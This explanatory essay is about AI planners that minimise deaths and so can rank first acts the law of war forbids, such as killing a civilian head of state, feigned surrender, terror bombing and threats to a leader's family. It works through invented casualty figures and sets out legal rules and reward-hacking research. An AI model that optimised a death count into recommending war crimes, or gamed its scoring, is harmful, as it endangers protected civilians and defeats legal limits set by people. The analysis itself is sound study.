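# AI planners that minimise casualties and the acts that law and norms forbid

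## The planner, the count of deaths and the rules of war

An AI planner is a computer system that generates or ranks courses of action, either for a human commander or for its own use. In military staff work, a course of action is a candidate plan that sets out which forces go where, in what order, against what, and for what purpose. The planner compares plans using its objective, which is the quantity it is built to maximise or minimise. Armed forces already estimate how many people an attack will kill, so the number of deaths is an obvious choice. A planner that minimises deaths can rank first a plan that international law forbids.

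Suppose a commander in a war between two states asks a planner for the course of action that would end the war with the fewest deaths. The planner compares two options, using figures invented for this example. A ground campaign would kill an estimated 9,000 people, nearly all of them soldiers. A missile strike on the enemy's president, a civilian who plays no part in running the war, would kill an estimated 20. The planner ranks the strike first because its only objective is to minimise deaths. But the strike would be a war crime, while the campaign may be lawful from start to finish.

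### Planning software in late 2026

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) bases its automated design on the four steps of military planning. In mission analysis, the staff works out what it must achieve, with which forces and under what limits. It then develops several courses of action and tests them in wargames, simulations and risk assessments, and the commander chooses one. Software can be used at any step. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far it has progressed, as Park and colleagues admit, because armies keep the details secret.

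The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a recommendation algorithm can then propose and rank the assets available for a strike, and the user compares them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former chief technology officer for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

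Nothing in CSIS's account suggests that Maven ranks whole campaigns by lives lost, which is very different from ranking aircraft by fuel. But Maven's wide use shows how many decisions a single ranking rule could affect. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference, the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official there credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October.

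Agent Network comes closer to the planner in the example. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says it covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

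American officers make the same promise about AI tools generally. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It also notes that, with Maven, a 20-person team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The objective matters even if no machine ever fires a weapon, because a small staff choosing within seconds from a ranked list depends a good deal on whatever ranked it.

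One experimental planner has a published scoring rule. COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, takes a mission, a map and a list of forces and drafts courses of action for a commander to amend. It remains a research platform: in July 2026 the laboratory was trying it out at Project Convergence, the Army's largest experimental exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). In the original tests, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, ran its plans in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II and scored each one as

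R = 10(A + E) − 10(B + F)

where A is the number of units that advance over a bridge, E the enemy units neutralised, B the retreats back over a bridge and F the friendly units lost. Leave the bridges aside and compare two imaginary plans. The first destroys 12 enemy units and loses 2 friendly ones, for a score of 100. The second destroys 5 and loses 1, for a score of 40. The first plan wins easily, although it wrecks 14 units in all against 6. In this formula enemy losses are a benefit, and the game's list of forces has no civilians in it at all. So "fewest deaths" is not what military planners have been scoring by default. It would be a deliberate change, and whoever made it would have to decide whether enemy soldiers belong in the total.

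Military staff usually write down the legal limits on a plan before they develop any options. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this step, called mission analysis. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass/fail requirements for a good brief. In one crisis, the United States acts to protect Cuban civilians even though Russia and China have vetoed a UN resolution to do so. Its commanders have also been ordered to plan for regime change, but not to carry it out. A brief earns credit if it points out the tension between the two tasks and keeps them separate.

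The best model got 62% of the items right. Models did best on the limits placed on the commander, at 72%. They passed 58% of items whose answer appeared in a single document but only 33% of those whose answer they had to infer, and six in ten failures were omissions. There is no human score for comparison, so it is unclear whether a staff of officers would do better. The results suggest that a planner will probably pick up a legal prohibition written into the orders, but is more likely to miss one that experienced officers take for granted and so never write down.

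### Why count deaths

Deaths make an attractive objective partly because they can be counted, while other measures of success in war, such as resolve, legitimacy and deterrence, have no natural unit. People who disagree about the justice of a war can also usually agree that, other things equal, fewer deaths would be better. Armed forces also have considerable practice at estimating deaths.

The best-known estimate is the non-combatant casualty value (NCV), which can mean either the number of civilian deaths planners expect from a strike or the number they will tolerate before someone more senior has to approve it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two American thresholds that the legal scholar Gregory McNeal pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary or the president had to review a strike if it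 was expected to kill 30 civilians. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported threshold was 35 for strikes in cities.

The practice grew out of an attempt to kill the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone found him getting into his car, but a military lawyer stopped the shot because four people nearby might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. Peter Gersten, the officer who ran the drone cell, told Defense Daily that US Central Command later held a conference to set allowances in advance, so that a commander with an allowance of six who saw four bystanders could go ahead without arguing the point. The allowance would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden, by Gersten's account, and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

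The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction since replaced by later versions, required casualty estimates only at the fifth and last level of assessment, and had commands keep population density tables for making them. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures and that nobody checked the anticipated deaths against the actual ones. The Pentagon says it dropped non-combatant casualty cut-off values in 2018 because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". A planner that minimised deaths would also need casualty estimates, and for whole campaigns rather than single buildings.

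David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thinks an NCV of zero backfires because it prolongs the campaign and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fare better when the NCV is low. Deptula counts deaths over the whole war, including the enemy's victims, while Woods looks at the harm from the strikes. The two counts can favour different policies, and the planner in the opening example used the wider one.

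An NCV was a threshold for seeking higher approval, not an objective. A commander with an allowance of 30 was not required to prefer a strike that killed three over one that killed twenty, and exceeding the allowance was not in itself a crime. Drinkall is clear that the figure is not a legal standard, and the legal standards work differently.

### Starting a war and fighting one

Two bodies of law apply to the killing of a foreign leader, and people often confuse them in public debate. The law on starting a war, *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may use force. Its central rule, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, bans the threat or use of force against another state. The Charter allows exceptions for self-defence and for force that the Security Council has authorised. The law on fighting a war, *jus in bello*, governs how each side conducts itself once fighting has begun. It is also called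 international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war.

A state can obey one body of law while breaking the other. A defender who is entirely within its rights under the Charter still may not bomb a school. An aggressor that attacks only military targets is still an aggressor. Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* puts the point in terms of cure: when a particular strike complies with the law of armed conflict, that does nothing to repair an illegal decision to use force. (The essay concerns the killings of Iranian leaders in 2026, whose legality lawyers dispute.)

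In peacetime, killing another country's head of state is a use of force against that country and infringes its sovereignty. It also violates the victim's immunity as a senior official and human right to life. A planner that recommends such a killing to prevent a war is therefore recommending an illegal act, even if the killing would save everyone who would have died in that war.

### Who may be attacked

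Once a war is under way, the first rule is distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, states this rule. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the rule also binds them as customary law.

The law of war sorts people by status and conduct before deaths are counted. Members of the armed forces, except medical and religious staff, are lawful targets even if they are not shooting at anyone, pose no danger and have done nothing wrong. Those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are protected, but the law does not limit how many of the others an attacker may kill. A campaign that kills thousands of conscripts can therefore be lawful, while deliberately killing one protected civilian is a war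 crime. Many people find this hard to accept, and a planner that only adds up lives has no basis for the distinction.

Civilians lose their protection "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in guidance that Just Security applies to political leaders, defines direct participation by three elements, all of which must be present:

1. Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to damage the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
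2. Direct causation: there must be a direct causal link between the act and that harm, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. Belligerent nexus: the act must be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

According to Just Security, a defence minister who approves individual strikes meets this test, as does a civilian who helps decide which targets to hit, how and when. Intelligence work counts if it is used in field operations, but not if it only informs political analysis.

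The meaning of "for such time" is disputed. On one view, a civilian who participates repeatedly is a continuous participant and can be attacked even between acts. On another, the civilian regains protection whenever the participation stops, which critics call a revolving door. For a planner, this means that the same strike on the same person might be lawful one day and unlawful the next.

Some heads of state are combatants and others are civilians. Saddam Hussein held the rank of field marshal in the Iraqi forces and was a combatant. The British monarch is commander-in-chief and wears a uniform at ceremonies, but the title alone does not make him a lawful target. An American president has the same title and also takes operational decisions. The essay's two writers disagree about such a leader. One would class as a combatant any formal commander-in-chief who regularly exercises military command,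 while the other would call the president a civilian who can be attacked only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Ordering an invasion does not make a leader a lawful target, even if the leader's death would stop it, because, in the essay's words, "the issue is function or conduct, not blame-worthiness." A planner that minimises deaths will tend to favour targeting such a leader, since removing the person most responsible for a war often seems likely to save the most lives.

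### Harm to bystanders

Proportionality is the rule that looks most like a calculation. Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect incidental harm to civilians that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must weigh harm to civilians and civilian objects against military advantage, which is not a number of lives. Enemy soldiers' deaths don't count as harm in this comparison. People often mistake the rule for a comparison of lives lost with lives saved.

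Chatham House (2018), the London policy institute, describes the procedure as assigning a value or weight to the expected harm and to the advantage, then balancing the two. It treats "excessive" as a wide but not indeterminate standard. The result therefore depends heavily on the advantage, and Articles of War's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* stresses that the attacker has to assess how much that advantage is worth. An attack that is nearly certain to kill civilians may be lawful if the advantage is large enough, while a small advantage may not justify even a few deaths.

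The rules of war judge an attack more by the harm the attacker expected than by the harm it caused. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon's report did not treat the strike as unlawful, because the general who approved it had not known civilians were there. The investigating officer wrote that the general would have refused if he had known.

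The rule also covers only incidental harm, meaning harm to people the attacker was not aiming at. It cannot justify an attack directed at a civilian, however great the advantage or the number of lives saved, because the principle of distinction already forbids it. A planner might find a narrow way round this. Suppose the protected president is visiting an army headquarters. The headquarters is a lawful target, so the president's death would be counted in the proportionality assessment with those of the cleaners and cooks. But if the real purpose of the strike is to kill the president, calling the death incidental is a pretence. A planner working from coordinates and casualty estimates has no obvious way to tell such a strike from one that is really aimed at the headquarters.

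The duty to take precautions is the closest the rules of war come to an instruction to minimise casualties. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental loss of civilian life. Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. An AI planner could follow these rules literally, but they cover only civilian deaths, require only what is feasible, and apply only to choices among lawful attacks. An army that could win by killing either 5,000 enemy soldiers or 500 has no duty under Article 57 to choose the 500.

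### Treachery, named targets and the American ban

The laws of war do not forbid singling out an individual by name, provided the attacker respects distinction, according to Just Security. Many people believe otherwise, but the practice is well established. In April 1943 American fighters shot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto. He was a combatant, they attacked openly, and it made no legal difference that they were looking for him in particular.

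The law does forbid treachery. Article 23(b) of the Hague Regulations of 1907 bans the treacherous killing or wounding of members of the enemy's nation or army. Additional Protocol I restates much of this as a ban on perfidy, which means leading an enemy to trust that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect you, with the intention of betraying that trust. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Ambushes and missile strikes without warning are not perfidious, because taking an enemy by surprise does not involve betraying his trust. The Hague Regulations separately prohibit poison and the misuse of a flag of truce.

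These rules govern the method of killing. A sniper may lawfully shoot a field marshal but an envoy under a white flag may not, though one person dies either way. This matters for planners because the treacherous option may well have the lowest expected toll, since a single killer at close range does less damage to the neighbourhood than a bomb.

International law has no definition of "assassination", as Articles of War's *State Practice in Assassination* (2024) points out. In wartime, lawyers mostly use the word for treacherous killing or for the killing of civilians for political reasons. A political norm against attacking enemy heads of state went further than the law, covering even leaders who were lawful targets. In September 1990 the chief of staff of the US Air Force lost his job after suggesting that Saddam Hussein should be the focus of American efforts, but in 2003 the United States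 opened a war with air strikes meant to kill him.

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, also forbids anyone who works for the US government, or acts on its behalf, to engage in assassination or conspire to do so. President Gerald Ford had issued the first such ban in 1976. The ban is domestic law, so it does not bind other states, and a president can change it with another order. The order does not define assassination, so in 1989 Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, wrote a memorandum on what the term covers. Parks placed open attacks on lawful wartime targets outside the ban, and argued that killing civilian scientists in key posts in a vital weapons programme would not be assassination either. Articles of War doubts that many states would accept the part about scientists. If an engineer instructed a planner to avoid assassination, someone would still have to decide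 whether the instruction covered those scientists.

The planner's estimate for the commander's strike is 20 deaths in each of the following cases, but their legal status differs. If the president is a figurehead, the strike is a war crime. If he spends his mornings approving target lists, he can lawfully be attacked while he does so, provided the deaths of people around him would not be excessive. If he holds a commission in the army, he is a lawful target at any time, unless the attacker comes under a flag of truce. If the two countries are not yet at war, the Charter forbids the strike as a use of force unless it is in self-defence or authorised by the Security Council.

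## When minimising deaths leads to a forbidden act

The missile strike in the opening example was certain to hit. Real attempts on a leader's life can fail, and a failed attempt may leave everyone worse off because the leader takes revenge. A planner that compares an attempt with a lawful campaign therefore has to average over success and failure. This average, the attempt's ex ante effect, can be much worse than the effect of a success.

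### The break-even point

Write p for the probability that the attempt succeeds. Let S be the expected deaths in the whole war if it succeeds, F the expected deaths if it fails, and C the expected deaths in the lawful campaign. A planner that minimises expected deaths ranks the attempt above the campaign when

pS + (1 − p)F < C

Usually a success would save lives compared with the campaign and a failure would cost them, so S is below C and C is below F. The condition then becomes

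p > (F − C) / (F − S)

The numerator is the number of extra deaths if the attempt fails, and the denominator is the difference in deaths between failure and success. If failure adds no deaths, the fraction is zero and the planner will recommend the attempt on any chance of success, even one in a thousand. If the leader's successor would fight a war at least as deadly as the campaign, the planner will not recommend the attempt, however likely it is to succeed.

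Suppose an invader holds a province, and the government that lost it has three options. (The figures are invented.) A ground campaign to retake the province would kill 40,000 people. Trying to assassinate the invader's president, a civilian who takes no direct part in the fighting, would lead to 20,000 deaths if it succeeded. If it failed, the army would have to fight the campaign anyway, against an enemy set on reprisals, and 45,000 would die. Either way, the government would get the province back. A settlement that gives up the province would lead to 2,000 deaths.

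A planner told only to keep deaths low picks the settlement and gives away the province, because keeping the province is not part of its objective. It would also settle in most wars, since a side that stops fighting usually saves lives, at least for a while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of failure in a mathematical model where resources are limited and the objective covers only some of the things people value. It derives conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low.

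The commander therefore adds a requirement that every plan must recover the province, which rules out the settlement. If the attempt has a 25% chance of success, its expected toll is

0.25 × 20,000 + 0.75 × 45,000 = 38,750

and it beats the campaign by 1,250 lives. The break-even probability is 5,000 / 25,000, or 20%. Before the commander stepped in, the planner's advice was lawful but useless. Now it recommends a war crime.

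Instead of requiring the province, the government could set a number of lives it would accept losing for it. If that number is above 38,000, the campaign and the attempt both beat the settlement, and if it is below 36,750, neither does. In between, only the attempt beats the settlement, so a government that keeps to the law should settle, while one willing to kill the president should fight. A forbidden option can therefore make a war look worth fighting when it otherwise would not, as well as replace a lawful way of fighting.

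A lead of 1,250 is fragile. Each percentage point of p changes the expected toll by 250 deaths, so a staff that put the chance of success at 19% would reverse the ranking. A campaign that killed 38,700 people, about 3% fewer than forecast, would also reverse it, as would a failure that led to 46,700 deaths instead of 45,000. So would any omitted effect of the attempt that added more than 1,250 expected deaths. For example, a 5% chance that the attempt brings the invader's ally into the war, killing 30,000 more people, adds 1,500.

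### What "fewest deaths" leaves open

The example has so far counted every death equally. The table divides the same totals by who dies.

| Who dies | Campaign | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Attempt on average (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 9,500 |
| Enemy soldiers | 24,000 | 11,000 | 24,000 | 20,750 |
| Civilians | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 |
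| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 38,750 |

A planner that counted only civilian deaths, as the legal duty to take precautions does, would choose the campaign, because 2,500 fewer civilians would die than in the attempt. Counting the planner's own soldiers as well would reduce the campaign's advantage to 2,000 lives. The attempt has fewer total deaths only because it spares 3,250 enemy soldiers, whom the law allows the attacker to kill. A government that cared only about its own troops would also choose the attempt, which would save 500 of them, and would accept the extra civilian deaths.

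*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) defines misweighting as giving one component of an objective too much or too little importance. Its experiments trained AI agents on nine faulty objectives in four simulated environments. Some of the faults were ontological, meaning the objective used the wrong quantity to represent a concept, and others were faults of scope, meaning it covered too small a domain. A death count has an ontological fault if the concern is harm, because it leaves out people who are maimed or displaced. It has a fault of scope if it stops at the ceasefire.

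The time limit matters a lot in the example. Suppose the president's death brings down the invader's government, and rival factions then fight for power. The attempt has only a one in four chance of succeeding and causing this, so the fighting would have to kill 5,000 people to cancel the expected gain of 1,250 lives. A planner that stopped counting when the province was free would leave out all of those deaths. But a longer count might also favour the attempt, if the president would otherwise invade again in five years.

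Another choice is whether to count only the deaths a government causes or also those it fails to prevent. The 5,000 extra deaths after a failed attempt are all enemy reprisals. If the planner excludes deaths the enemy causes, a failed attempt counts as no deadlier than the campaign, and the break-even probability falls to zero. If the planner includes deaths its own side allows, the settlement may look worse, because its death toll then includes anyone the invader kills in the ceded province.

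The planner also considers only one war at a time. If the attempt made killing heads of state slightly more normal, and this raised the chance of a later war that kills 200,000 people by one percentage point, it would add 2,000 expected deaths. It could also prevent deaths if rulers who feared for their own lives started fewer wars. Any estimate of either effect would be a guess, and either effect could be larger than the difference in expected deaths between the planner's options.

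An average doesn't show how often a plan goes wrong. Three attempts in four end with more people dead than the campaign would have killed. A planner that minimised the worst case would never recommend the attempt if failure would leave more people dead than the campaign, however likely success was. But a cautious planner wouldn't always choose the campaign. Suppose a long ground war carries a 5% chance of nuclear use, whether or not an attempt has failed first, and a successful attempt removes that risk. The attempt then lowers the risk to 3.75%, so a planner built to avoid nuclear war would choose it.

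### Why a longer list of plans can mislead

Even with the right objective, a planner can only estimate how many people each plan would kill. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so a planner that chooses the plan with the lowest estimate tends to choose one whose estimate is too low. This can happen even when its estimates are right on average across all plans. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

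The effect grows with the number of options. An explainer, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, covers the case where all the options are equally good and only the errors in their estimates differ. With three options, the one that looks best turns out worse than its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30, the average gap is about two standard deviations.

The curse weakens when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbours is one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At a gap of three, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (The correction was needed because a faulty simulation had made the curse look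 milder: the original paper gave 0.22 where the right figure was 0.54.)

Suppose the planner now generates variants of the attempt on the president, with different routes, weapons and dates. Every variant would actually cause 2,000 more deaths than the campaign, but the planner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2,000 deaths. With three variants, the one with the lowest estimate will appear to cause about 300 more deaths than the campaign, on average, and the planner will usually reject it. With 30 variants, the lowest estimate will average about 2,000 deaths below the campaign's, only because there are more variants to choose from.

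A planner that searched through many versions of the ground campaign would probably overestimate the best of those too. But the search favours options whose estimates are noisier. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 ways of saving lives, half "grounded" and half "speculative". The true effects of both had the same spread, but the errors for the speculative ones were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative option 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative options saved nearly twice as many lives.

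Killing a head of state is probably closer to the speculative group. The forecast depends on who would take over and what that person would do, and there are few similar cases. Military staffs have far more experience of ground combat, although their forecasts of how long a whole war will last may be little better.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which is what the planner would have expected before studying that particular option. The estimate gets the weight

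α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²)

and the prior gets the rest. In titotal's simulation α is 0.8 for the grounded options and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With this correction the evaluator chose a grounded option 90% of the time and was right in 75% of cases.

If the estimate for the attempt on the president gets a weight of 0.2, and the prior is that attempts on leaders lead to as many deaths as a campaign, the estimated saving of 1,250 lives shrinks to 250 and the attempt still ranks first. If the prior is that such attempts cause 1,000 more deaths on average, the corrected figure is a loss of 550 lives and the campaign ranks first. The correction is therefore only as good as the evidence on past attempts used to set the prior. titotal adds that in practice nobody knows either of the spreads in the formula, and that a badly chosen correction could make matters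 worse. The curse is also smaller when options share the same errors, as 30 versions of one assassination surely would, but a shared mistake, such as a false belief that the vice-president wants peace, would make all 30 look good.

Testing the chosen plan in a simulation may not expose the error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses an artificial version of a real problem, matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in which no method could beat random assignment. Researchers commonly evaluate such methods by using a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under different choices. In this case, that evaluation showed employment gains of about 60%. The paper also shows that accurate models do not prevent the problem, and neither does training one model to choose the policy and another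 to judge it. A war simulator is also a model that estimates outcomes nobody has observed, so the top-ranked plan may rank first because of the simulator's mistakes.

Language models make long lists easy to produce. In a common technique called best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves steadily in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. They highlight the case where quality rises and then falls. In that case some searching helps, but it is hard to know when to stop.

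A filter that removes illegal plans before the ranking would solve the problem if it never made mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) calculate the effect of such mistakes in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. If 1% of all the samples a model produces are unsafe, get past the filter and outscore every safe one, the system will choose an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when it draws 100 samples, and 99% of the time when it draws 500. The result depends on the unsafe answers having the higher scores, which is the case for a planner that minimises deaths once an attempt clears the break-even point.

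### Other forbidden acts that can save lives

Nothing in the break-even condition is specific to killing leaders. It applies to any illegal act that might shorten a war or a battle.

Suppose a company of soldiers is holding a fortified village. An assault would kill 60 people across both sides. If the attackers pretended to surrender, got close and then opened fire, 15 would die. This is perfidy, as defined earlier. A planner that counted only the deaths in this battle would recommend it, because it saves 45 lives. But an enemy who has seen one false surrender will be quicker to shoot people who are really giving up. If 900 soldiers try to surrender during the rest of the war, and the trick raises the share who die doing so by more than five percentage points, it causes more deaths than it prevents.

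Buchan, in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, argues that the ban on attacking people who have surrendered arose because there was no military need to target them. False surrenders weaken that reasoning, since a person with their hands up may still be dangerous. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) treats punishment as a way to deter soldiers from faking protected status.

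The false surrender is hardest to classify if the attackers use it to take the whole company prisoner and nobody dies. According to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that customary law forbids capturing people by perfidy, while the United States disagrees. A commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network lists feigned surrender as an example of perfidy, provided that it leads to killing or wounding. Even on the American view, the attackers could not lawfully use a white flag, because misusing a flag of truce is a separate offence.

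A terror attack can lower the expected death toll even if it will probably fail. Suppose bombing a residential district would kill 3,000 civilians and might shock the enemy into surrendering, while the war would otherwise kill 40,000 people. If surrender would prevent all further deaths, the bombing lowers the expected toll whenever its chance of working is above 7.5%. If it fails, there are still 40,000 deaths to prevent, so the planner recommends a second attack on the same grounds. After 14 failures, the attacks have killed 42,000 people. A sensible planner would lower its estimate of success after each failure, but its designers have to build that in. The law forbids even the first attack, because civilians may not be the target, and Drinkall notes that an attack without a specific military objective counts as indiscriminate.

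A threat can appear to cause even fewer deaths. Attackers could tell the enemy president that his wife and three children will die unless his army withdraws. If he believes them and complies, nobody dies. If he refuses and they carry out the threat, four more people die in a war that kills 40,000. On those figures, the threat lowers expected deaths if it has even a one in 9,000 chance of working. Holding the family for this purpose would be hostage-taking, which the Geneva Conventions forbid, and killing them would be a direct attack on civilians. It is less clear whether the law forbids a threat made from a distance and never carried out. A planner that only counts deaths would not rule out hostage-taking or the distant threat, because its total leaves out fear and coercion.

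The forbidden method can be the less harmful one even within a single fight. Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, although police use tear gas on crowds they would never be allowed to shoot. A squad may therefore throw a fragmentation grenade into an enemy bunker but not a tear-gas grenade.

The United States has tried to keep some exceptions. In *Executive Order 11850*, Ford (1975) renounced the first use of these agents in war except in defensive operations "to save lives". The order allows them, for example, when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack and gas could reduce civilian casualties. The Convention, which came into force in 1997, contains no general exception for saving lives, though lawyers can argue about what counts as a method of warfare.

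How many lives the gas saves depends on what the soldiers do next. Tear gas that ends in a surrender spares everyone in the bunker, but if it drives them into machine-gun fire, it is part of the attack. Soldiers who cannot tell which gas they are breathing may also respond with something worse. In 2025 the treaty's watchdog, the OPCW (2025), confirmed for a second time that samples from near the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas. Ukraine told the OPCW that more than 2,862 of its servicemen had sought medical care for symptoms of chemical exposure, mostly from munitions of unspecified types. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) covers an inquiry that Ukraine carried out with the OPCW's help. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that later the same month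 more than 30 countries called for an immediate end to the practice, in a statement that covered riot-control agents as well as toxic chemicals.

### The argument that sharp wars are brief

The idea that harsher methods can save lives is much older than planning software. In April 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union issued its army the Lieber Code (formally *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*), a code of conduct drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. Article 29 states that vigorous war is better for humanity because "Sharp wars are brief."

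Harsher methods save lives by shortening a war only if the war shortens by a larger factor than the killing intensifies. A war that kills 1,000 people a month for 40 months kills 40,000. If harsher methods triple the monthly toll, they save lives only if the war ends within about 13 months, a third of the original time. The enemy can also adopt the same methods, which raises the death rate again and may not shorten the war.

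The Code applied the argument in specific rules. Article 17 permits an army to starve the enemy, "armed or unarmed", to bring about a quicker defeat. Under Article 18, if the commander of a besieged town sends out its non-combatants to save food, the besiegers may drive them back in to hasten the surrender. Additional Protocol I now forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. A planner that applied the 1863 rules would therefore have lawful options that one that applied today's law must reject, even if both made the same forecasts.

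But the Lieber Code does not apply the argument to every act. It bans poison, torture to extract confessions and perfidy, with no exception for cases where they would end the war sooner. Article 148 forbids declaring an enemy an outlaw whom anyone may kill, and calls rewards for assassination "relapses into barbarism". It also demands the "sternest retaliation" for a murder committed in response to such a declaration. In the example, retaliation adds deaths to both S and F, so even a successful assassination may save fewer lives than it first appears.

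Article 16 excludes from military necessity any hostile act that makes the return to peace "unnecessarily difficult". This is partly about how long to keep counting deaths. An act that wins the war this year but leaves an enemy who will never again trust a truce does harm that a count of this year's deaths would miss.

### Wrong metric, wrong estimate or neither

A planner can rank a forbidden act first for different reasons, which call for different responses. Sometimes the metric is wrong. In the example, the settlement ranked first because the objective ignored the province, and the false surrender scored well because the count covered only the village. In both cases, someone has to change what the planner counts, because better intelligence would only help it pursue the wrong goal more accurately.

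In other cases the planner uses the right metric but estimates it wrongly. The best-looking of the 30 variants of the attempt seemed to save about 2,000 lives but would have caused 2,000 more deaths than the campaign. A planner with a perfect objective would still have ranked it first. Terror bombing can fail in this way too, if the planner overestimates how easily a population will give in. Better evidence, a sceptical prior and a shorter list of options can reduce such errors, but changing the objective would not.

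The act can also be illegal when both the metric and the estimate are right. If the attempt's chance of success were raised to 90%, and the planner had correctly counted everyone's deaths over a long enough period, the expected toll would be 22,500, which is 17,500 fewer than the campaign's. The president would still be a civilian who takes no direct part in hostilities, so killing him would still be a war crime. Someone who wants the planner to obey the rule in this case has to accept 17,500 more expected deaths and needs a moral or practical reason to do so.

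People can mistake one situation for another. Someone who finds the last case unbearable may insist that the estimates must be wrong, and so avoid having to defend the rule. Others, impressed by the arithmetic, may believe that the law is causing thousands of deaths when the apparent saving is only an error in the estimates. The commander's screen looks the same in both situations, with a forbidden plan ranked first and fewer predicted deaths beside it. The size of the gap gives some guidance, since a lead of 1,250 in 40,000 could easily come from error, while a lead of 17,500 would require a much larger one. But a long search can also produce large gaps through error, so the commander needs to know how many plans the planner considered and how accurate its past forecasts were.

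## Killings of national leaders: evidence from attempts that hit or missed

A commander checking a planner's forecast for a killing needs to know what earlier attempts on leaders led to. Comparing countries before and after an assassination is a poor way to find out, because assassins tend to strike when a country is already in trouble. If a war ends a year after the ruler's murder, the murder may have ended it, or the war may already have been going badly, which led someone to kill the ruler.

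*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) avoids much of this problem by comparing leaders who died in assassination attempts with leaders who survived them.

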